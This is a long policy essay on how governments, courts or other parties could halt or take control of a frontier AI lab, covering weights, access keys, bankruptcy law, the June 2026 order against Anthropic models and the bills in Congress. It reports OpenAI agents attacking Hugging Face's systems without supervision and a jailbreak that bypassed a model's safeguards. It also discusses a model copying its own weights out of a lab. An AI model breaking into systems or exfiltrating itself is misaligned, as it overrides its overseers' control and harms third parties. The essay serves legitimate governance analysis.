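The Flint takeover was also badly designed. The law already had words like "safety", so adding that word to the mandate would not have been enough. Flint needed someone outside the emergency manager's chain of command who could overrule dangerous cost cuts. The environmental regulator should have been that check, but it belonged to the same state administration as the emergency managers, and the city council had lost its vote. The separate monitor at Rikers Island comes closer to such a check, though he can only report to the judge.

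Whether a government can find a better operator depends mostly on how many qualified people are available. It can train people and ask a lab to document its systems, but it will probably never have a spare team as good as the one it is replacing, so a takeover would cause some disruption however the clause is worded. Better wording also can't secure practical control when staff, machines or copies of the weights are in another country. In the Nexperia case, a Dutch court could not make managers in Dongguan obey it. A controller can only try to secure what matters before anyone has a reason to resist, which at Nexperia would have meant building up enough packaging capacity outside China years earlier.

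Some of these repairs also conflict. A trigger that is clear and easy to use will produce more mistaken takeovers. A controller with a broad mandate is less likely to ignore a danger outside the original brief, as Flint's managers did, but needs more skills and will take longer to finish. At an AI lab, it may be safer to give the controller a small job, such as stopping one training run and guarding the weights, and leave the rest of the company to its managers. That only works if someone else can overrule the controller when the job puts people in danger, as it could if it involved shutting down a model that a hospital depends on.

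## What a controller would have to hold in an AI lab

A court order can immediately give an outsider the directors' legal powers, but not the passwords to the lab's systems. Even a controller whose only job is to stop one training run needs someone who can find the run and enter the command. Unlike a prison or a steelworks, which stays in place while control changes hands, an AI lab's most valuable property is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. These files are often stored on another company's machines, and the people who understand them can resign.

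### From a court order to a working password

The table lists what gives someone practical control of a lab. The times are rough estimates for a lab whose staff cooperate.

| What the controller needs | Does a legal order transfer it? | How fast | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the lab owns them, but not copies that others hold | Days or weeks to find every copy | Someone copies or deletes them |
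| Access keys and passwords | It can require staff to hand them over | Hours | A forgotten account stays open, or a hasty change shuts down a service |
| Compute | Yes for the lab's own machines; rented ones depend on the contract | Hours, if the cloud company helps | The cloud company ends the contract |
| Data | Only the rights the lab had | Days to find, longer to check the rights | Private information leaks |
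| Code | Usually | Hours to secure, months for outsiders to understand | Someone sabotages it |
| Customer connections | Usually, since the contracts stay with the company | At once, if the service keeps running | A sudden change breaks customers' systems |
| Security staff | No, the controller has to persuade them to stay | The same day, if they agree | They leave when theft is most likely |
| Researchers' unwritten knowledge | No | Months, if ever | They take it to a competitor |

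Weights can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days. A controller should confirm that such a limit is working before telling the managers anything.

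A controller would also have to find many copies of the model. Labs save partly trained versions during training, run the finished model in several data centres and let cloud companies offer it to their own customers. Some copies are out of the lab's reach, such as the versions of Claude that the Pentagon has deployed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. A private controller would face the same problem when the lab's staff were most distracted.

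Access keys give the controller the quickest hold on everything else, but the order of work matters:

1. Ask the cloud companies to preserve the logs and block large transfers.
2. Take over the top-level administrator accounts, and require two people to approve each use.
3. Suspend the accounts of managers who might resist.
4. Replace the remaining keys over the following days.

Replacing every key on the first morning would be a mistake because programs use keys too, and the change could cut off customers or disable the software that monitors the lab's models. The security staff are most likely to know what each key does, so the controller should try hard to keep them, with bonuses if necessary.

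Rented compute depends on a contract that the controller did not negotiate. If the contract lets the cloud company terminate when control of the lab changes, the company could respond to a takeover by switching off the machines. To prevent this, a lab's cloud companies could sign something like a PFI direct agreement in advance, promising to follow the controller's instructions and keep the machines on for a fixed period as long as someone pays. Jhallard, the former frontier-lab worker, says labs' commitments to buy computing run to ten or eleven figures in dollars. A lab that owed $12 billion a year would have to find $1 billion for each month of a freeze, even if the machines sat idle, unless it could rent the capacity to someone else.

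### Freezing, maintaining and developing

How much of this the controller needs depends on the job. Freezing a project means stopping its training runs and tests, preventing new ones, and keeping the weights and logs safe. This doesn't require understanding why the model behaves as it does. A few dozen people could probably manage it, even at a large lab. Most would be administrators and security staff working in shifts, but the controller would also need a few engineers who know where everything runs. In July 2026, even OpenAI's staff took six days to notice that they had missed one version of the models they were shutting down.

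Keeping an existing service running safely probably takes hundreds of people at a lab with many business customers. The model can stay as it is, but machines break down, software needs security updates, and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Someone also has to answer customers and watch for misuse. A copy of the code, like the one a customer gets from software escrow, would supply only a small part of what a controller needs. A list of critical customers and systems, prepared in advance like a bank's living will, would help much more.

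A controller who wanted to continue development might need to keep nearly all the staff. Jhallard argues that there is no recipe for a leading model that a new manager could follow. Researchers often make big decisions on instinct and under time pressure, and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. Their expertise is divided among many specialities, so losing a few people can delay a whole team. Jhallard's best example is Meta, which hired prominent researchers away from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leading American labs when the essay appeared. A court order is unlikely to rebuild a successful team if money alone could not.

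A safety takeover would probably combine the first two jobs, freezing the research while keeping the public service running. The controller would have to separate the research from the service, because the same engineers and machines may support both.

The staff a controller needs for a repair depends on the fault. A small team can cut off a model's internet access or put a stricter filter in front of it. But if the fault is in the weights, the controller may have to retrain the model, which would require many of the researchers who made it. Jhallard imagines a government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's safeguards, and expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to be the first to leave. A takeover meant to enforce safeguards would upset different people, and the alignment researchers might be the most willing to stay.

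### OpenAI in November 2023

The best evidence that formal authority can fail when staff refuse to accept it comes from OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear authority to do this because it ran the non-profit that controlled the business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. The board named an interim chief executive on Friday and replaced her on Sunday.

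By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and its supplier of computing, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had supported the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a largely new board.

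OpenAI's staff had unusual bargaining power that week. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could offer them computing power and already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. The board never gave them a convincing explanation. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Employees might respond differently to a controller who could show them an independent finding that a model had broken into another company's systems.

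A mass resignation would ruin a controller's attempt to develop the next model, but it would largely achieve the aim of a controller who only wanted to freeze the project, provided that enough security staff stayed to guard the weights. OpenAI's staff, however, were threatening to continue their work at Microsoft. A court can forbid departing employees to take files, but they would keep their knowledge, and California law generally lets them join a competitor immediately. A freeze that covered only the original company could therefore move the project somewhere else, possibly with weaker safeguards.

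### What bankruptcy law does with AI assets

A controller may also have to deal with bankruptcy, particularly if the takeover scares away customers and investors. When an American company files for bankruptcy, nearly all its property becomes part of an estate, which the court supervises for the benefit of creditors. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, stresses that the estate gets only the rights the company already had. If the company adapted someone else's private model, the original licence limits its claim to the result. If it only paid for access to a model such as ChatGPT, it has no weights to sell. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and run the platform for it, as frontier labs do. A lab that trained its own model would very probably own the weights, but might not own all the data or software it used.

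A bankrupt company may be unable to transfer its licences to other companies' intellectual property without the licensors' consent. It can normally keep its useful contracts, and even transfer them to a buyer despite a clause forbidding it, but Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that courts have made an exception for non-exclusive licences of intellectual property.

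Courts disagree about whether the company itself can keep such a licence. In the regions that include Delaware and California, it needs the licensor's consent even if it doesn't plan to transfer the licence. Courts in some other regions consider whether it actually intends a transfer. A bankruptcy court in New York lets existing managers keep the licence but doesn't let a trustee who replaces them keep it. Under that approach, a bankrupt lab could lose software or data it needs if a trustee replaced its managers. Labs could reduce this risk by negotiating licences that expressly allow a controller to use them.

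Trade secrets, such as a lab's training methods, count as intellectual property in bankruptcy, so the estate can sell them. But they are valuable only while they stay secret, and bidders will want to inspect them. Secrecy may matter even more for material that AI produces, because copyright may not protect it without enough human authorship, as Morgan Lewis points out. AI now writes much of the code at frontier labs.

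The company may have promised its customers not to sell user data. The court can have an independent privacy ombudsman appointed to advise on a sale that includes personal information.

The usual way to sell a bankrupt company's assets quickly is "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes them without the company's old debts and most claims against it. This helps creditors, since buyers will pay more. But the procedure would not automatically require the buyer of a frontier model to follow the seller's voluntary safety framework, so someone would have to write that condition into the sale.

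### Character.AI

In June 2026, Morgan Lewis wrote that there had been virtually no bankruptcy cases to guide courts on AI assets. One began on 12 October, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware after a series of lawsuits and regulatory problems. Character.AI was a companion-chatbot service, on which people talk to AI characters, and not a frontier lab. Its managers stayed in charge after the filing. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service would keep running while the company looked for a buyer, and would shut down if nobody wanted to continue it.

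Some of the handover was under way before the filing. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI signed a transition services agreement with Disney on 18 September, more than three weeks earlier. Companies use such agreements to keep essential services running while they transfer assets. Disney then made the opening bid for part of Character.AI's property.

The opening bidder for Character.AI's chatbot service was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed a day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the backer be revealed, and that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. If a frontier lab's weights were for sale, the court would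 need to know who was behind a bidder before letting it see anything sensitive.

Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected to the proposed terms of sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy and could have resold the data. Bidders had also received information about the company's safety failures that the court and the states had not seen. The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. It may have wanted the engineers too, and a buyer of a frontier lab would almost certainly make sure it got them.

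Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's brand, apps and AI models at a price of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale includes user data so that people can keep their characters and chats, but excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Disney pays $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month, about 80 days after filing.

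Character.AI's sale is quick for a bankruptcy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that deleting children's chats does not necessarily remove what a model learned from them. The states had asked the court to exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with personal information collected from young children through its Kurbo programme. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in most important respects, where each model's training data came from. Jones wanted the sale to wait until someone had reviewed those records, but the privacy ombudsman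 was appointed only 13 days before the auction.

The Disney licence would be a bigger problem at a frontier lab. Licensing the same property to several companies can raise more money for creditors, but if the property were a dangerous model, each licence that included the weights would create another copy to guard.

### Internal models, foreign offices and AI agents

A controller can find out about a public service by using it, but might not know to ask about models that a lab keeps for internal use, which may have no customers and no public name. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that someone could steal an internal model or misuse it from inside the company, and that a sufficiently capable model could copy its own weights out of the lab before its training finished. The lab should therefore keep a register of every model it has trained or is training, with the location of each copy, and an outsider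 should check the register regularly. The takeover order should cover all these models, including partly trained versions.

A foreign office might refuse to cooperate, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did. If headquarters holds the keys, the controller can cut off that office's access to weights stored elsewhere. If the office has its own copy in a local data centre, the controller will probably need help from a court in that country, and the office could copy the weights again before the court acts. It would be safer to keep the most dangerous weights out of foreign offices.

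AI agents make a lab both easier and harder to take over. They now do much of the routine work, so a controller may need to persuade fewer people to stay. Jhallard suggests that a lab which depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. Nobody knows how far automation will go, and the last 50 people might be impossible to replace.

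The agents also have their own access keys and unfinished tasks, and may keep working after the managers have left. Shutting them all down could stop the lab's security monitoring. Leaving them on means trusting them, which is uncomfortable if the takeover happened because one of the lab's models misbehaved. The model under investigation might even be the one best able to search the logs. The controller could use another company's model instead, but its supplier could withdraw it. Jhallard recalls that staff at xAI, another AI company, used Anthropic's Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off. The controller should arrange access to an independent model beforehand and limit what that model can change.

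Once a lab has published a model's weights for anyone to download, a controller can remove the official copy and stop helping people use the model, but can't delete the copies that thousands of strangers may have downloaded. The FTC could order WW to destroy its models because WW still controlled them. To have that option with an AI lab's weights, a controller would have to act before the lab published them.

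## Government powers over frontier AI companies

The US government has never put its own manager in charge of a frontier AI lab, but in June 2026 it forced one to withdraw two models. Since then, members of Congress and Anthropic itself have drafted at least five proposals for stopping dangerous models under clearer rules. All five would let officials or judges give orders to a lab, but none appears to let an outsider run it.

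### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The government relied on export-control law, which restricts what foreigners may receive from American companies. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

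The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

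The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns first. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, wrote the next day that both models should return to their users with the department's permission. Anthropic's account of the original letter mentions no condition for ending the ban.

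The June order clearly had only one of the five elements of a takeover, a holder of the power. The trigger was apparently officials' belief that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but no published rule specified how serious a bypass had to be. No controller took charge, so Anthropic's managers decided how to comply and chose a much wider shutdown than the government had asked for. A legal challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this field, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic would have had to rely mostly on constitutional arguments. No process for returning control was needed, since Anthropic had kept it.

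Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. A method that helps a foreign hacker get past Fable's safeguards would help an American one too. A ban on foreign staff could also lock out some of the people best able to fix the fault, because frontier labs hire many engineers from abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. The government probably used export controls because they were available and quick, much as the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on essential goods against Nexperia.

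### Laws and promises already in place

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating a general power to take a dangerous model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern about a risk on a European scale, ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

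The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably would not cover a model that a California lab used only for its own research. This gap is serious because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally.

The three American state laws rely on disclosure and fines. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois has much the same rules on safety frameworks and incident reports as the other two states, and is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws puts an outsider in charge of a lab. Fines under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face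 its strictest rules.

According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, New York's law shares SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm. A June draft of federal legislation did not require actual harm.

At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. A company that misses either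 deadline will not have broken the law.

### The proposals in Congress

The table sets out the five proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What they can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials deem a system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or restrict the system | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
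| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | In committee; one sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse approval or block a dangerous model | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | A model fails federal standards, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Block a release or order a halt | Discussion draft |
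| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Block a release or stop use | Confidential draft that Politico obtained in October |

Little time remains to pass the five bills. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who wrote or co-wrote most of the five, will control the next Congress.

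The AI Kill Switch Act was the quickest response to the Hugging Face break-in. A bipartisan group including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the government could shut down or restrict risky models. The trigger seems very broad. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the bill as covering systems deemed *capable* of causing catastrophic harm, whereas the emergency powers in the other bills require an imminent danger. OpenAI gave its Astra model the top rating for cyber capability in September, so officials might well deem Astra capable of catastrophic harm even if all its safeguards worked.

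California senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI had already argued openly for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised a separate idea, placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and said that only legislation could make every company accept them. His bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the labs. Targeted News Service carried his announcement on 3 December.

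The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the bills, would instead place government evaluators inside the labs. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and evaluators would test them before labs used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or how much computing power and other inputs it uses to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. Most of these provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

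### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined her. Hashim and colleagues note that the new version would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is still worth examining closely because it sets out an emergency procedure step by step.

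The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The procedure would then work like this:

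1. The largest developers must hire a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary can also act without such a report.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the facts. The lab normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
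3. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must show it the information behind the order and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. To continue, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. This lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after looking at the facts again.
5. The lab can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.
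6. The secretary must lift the order once the lab meets the conditions written into it or the danger has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

Suppose the secretary serves an order without notice on 1 March and the lab asks for a hearing the same day. The secretary has until 31 March to decide, and the provisional order lapses on 7 April unless a final one replaces it. The final order could then run until early July. Together, the two orders could last about four months, longer than the three months jhallard estimates it takes a model to fall behind the frontier. No judge could review the provisional order until the final one was issued, unless the lab argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. But the orders would cover only the models they name and others derived from them, so the lab could keep working on its other models.

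The hearing is the weakest part of this procedure, because the secretary would be judging their own order. A separate officer may conduct the hearing, but the secretary chooses that officer.

The text is much better at preventing evasion. An order would cover any altered version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would also bind the lab's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the lab. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million for each day of the breach, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

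The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even so, it might not have prevented the June order. Anthropic says the jailbreak in that case was far below the threshold. But officials had cited national security in general terms, so they could have argued that they were not acting on a catastrophic risk and that the procedure did not apply.

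The Hugging Face break-in would have been harder to judge. It caused far less than $1 billion of damage, but the test concerns what a model might do next, and OpenAI's agents were attacking other companies' systems without supervision, which is one of the listed dangers. OpenAI would at least have had to report the break-in, because the bill counts any "loss of control" as a reportable incident, even if nobody is harmed. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that it has happened.

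### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would use similar thresholds but make the government go to court before halting a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the draft. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, DC would decide whether to halt the model.

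American courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so going to a judge first need not be slow. Proof would be harder, because a judge would want evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators might not have any until it was too late to help. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, less than the 72 hours the evaluators would be given to submit their report.

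Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. This is plausible because officials acted without asking a judge when they issued the June order. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June, but the company promised to rewrite part of it after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

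Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives Anthropic some credit because a test that a court can enforce is worth far more than voluntary principles. But he warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Anthropic's draft would have protected it better in June, which may be part of why the company wrote it. That does not make the idea wrong, since the draft would also protect a lab that officials had targeted for political reasons.

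### Orders, not managers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives nobody the power to appoint a manager, receiver or conservator. The secretary can describe what would remove the danger, but only the lab can do it. If the lab refuses, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction or some "other order requiring compliance". If the lab kept defying court orders, a judge might read those words as permission to appoint a receiver, like the one Judge Henderson appointed for California's prison medical service. But the bill does not mention receivers, and judges usually try every other remedy first.

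The other proposals appear similar, based on published descriptions. The Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown. The MONITOR Act would let them refuse to approve a model, and Anthropic's draft would let a judge block one. The SAFE AI Act would intrude furthest on a lab's management, because officials could limit how quickly the lab made its models more capable. Its resident evaluators would also see a great deal but, like the monitor at Rikers Island, could not give orders to staff.

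So none of the five seems to let an outsider act in the managers' place, as the UK's steel Act does. American officials could only punish a lab that disobeyed or ask a court to repeat the order. That would probably be enough to stop a model, because few executives would risk prison to keep one running. These powers would be much less useful if the lab needed to move the weights to a safer server or rebuild its security, because managers can obey such an order slowly and badly.

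In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that went further. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which never became law, would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems, with emergency powers that included seizing model weights.

Seizing the weights would give the government the lab's most valuable property, but not the means to run the lab. Officials would also hold a dangerous model, which may worry people who distrust the government more than leaving it with the company would. Taking weights for public use could also entitle the owners to compensation, as the coal mines' owners were after 1943. These problems may partly explain why the 2026 bills provide only for orders. Congress would also agree more easily to a power that leaves a company's property alone.

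### Objections and replies

Some critics think these powers are too vague. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary from the governance blog Bureau of AI, criticises the federal bills and the recommendations California released in November for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe and know how to stop it. This criticism only partly applies to the July FRONTIER text, which defines a catastrophe in numbers but defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". The text requires a technical assessment before a final order if the secretary has published methods for making one, but it does not require the secretary to publish any. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, defends it as targeted and its standards as "clear" and "uniform".

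The blog also complains that the shutdown procedures may never have been tested. None of the sponsors' statements addresses this. In July, OpenAI's own staff overlooked a running model, which suggests that testing the procedures matters.

A constitutional objection concerns prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing before a court has found the publication unlawful. American judges are very suspicious of it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that export controls requiring a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling.

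The MONITOR Act would be most exposed to this argument, because it would require advance permission even for releases that endanger nobody. An emergency order is easier to defend, since it applies to one danger for a limited time. The government would also argue that a model that breaks into computers is acting rather than speaking. That seems right for an AI agent, but less convincing when a lab wants to publish weights for researchers to study. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who co-wrote the SAFE AI Act's outline, gives the practical case for checking first. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

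The Trump administration has also argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the Kill Switch Act and answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". This is a fair point about customers, who may trust a product more if someone can stop it, but a lab could still lose three months to a mistaken order.

The hardest objection to answer is that the government may not have enough people who can use these powers well. In June the Commerce Department took 18 days to clear two models after concerns about what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. The July FRONTIER Act would give a new undersecretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and the largest labs up to a year from the first licence to hire one. For about 18 months, the secretary could therefore have the power to halt a model without the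 licensed evaluators who are supposed to say when to use it.

Supporters of the bill hope that private evaluators will make up for the government's lack of staff. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of AI companies, praises the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in Capitol Releases' collection of supporters' statements. The bill also requires the GAO to report every year on whether there are enough evaluators and whether they are independent of the industry. In a later statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan responds to those who want more time by saying that Congress must act "before the next major incident".

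Other critics think the bills do too little. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July version would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's revision deals with the state law objection. The whistleblower objection needs some qualification, because the July text lets any member of the public, including a lab's employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the undersecretary. But it does not stop the lab from firing employees for reporting. An engineer who saw what OpenAI's internal team saw in May could have raised the alarm weeks before the break-in, but would have risked losing their job.

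## Who could hold a right to step in at an AI lab

None of the American bills would let an outsider run a lab, so a takeover right would have to come from a different law, a contract or the lab's own charter. Its drafters would have to choose a holder, who decides when to step in, and a controller, who then runs the lab. One party could do both jobs, but it would need competence, speed, independence and accountability, and no candidate has all four.

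| Candidate | Competence | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Limited, but it could hire | Days | Separate from the lab, but may want its models | Courts, legislators and voters |
| Court-appointed receiver | Depends on the person and on which staff stay | Months, or days if chosen in advance | High | The judge |
| Cloud or chip company | Can stop machines, but not run a lab | Minutes or hours for a cloud company | Low, as the lab is a big customer | Its own shareholders |
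| Lender or insurer | Low | Weeks after a missed payment | Low, as it wants its money back | Its own investors |
| Rival lab | High | Days | Very low | Its own shareholders |
| Trust or foundation inside the company | Low without its own staff | Days on paper | Varies | Often weak |

Congress could give an agency authority over every lab, including those that would never sign a takeover clause. The US government acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but it has few people who could run a lab. The agency's head might also have little protection from a president who wanted a particular result.

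A receiver has no AI models to sell and answers to a judge, who can replace the receiver for poor performance. The main problem is finding a suitable person, which took most of a year in both prison cases. Courts could keep a list of vetted candidates, but the candidates would have to keep up with a field that changes every few months.

### Cloud companies and chipmakers

A cloud company can stop a lab faster than anyone else because it controls the computers the lab uses. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. The biggest labs negotiate their own contracts and publish little of them, so outsiders can't tell whether those labs' cloud suppliers have the same right.

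There is no public record of a cloud company suspending a frontier lab on safety grounds, but Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, over posts that encouraged violence. Amazon gave about a day's notice, and a federal judge refused to order it to restore the service. Parler returned about five weeks later with another host. The suspension took Parler offline but gave Amazon no say in how its managers ran it. A frontier lab would struggle to find enough spare chips elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several suppliers and could move some work between them.

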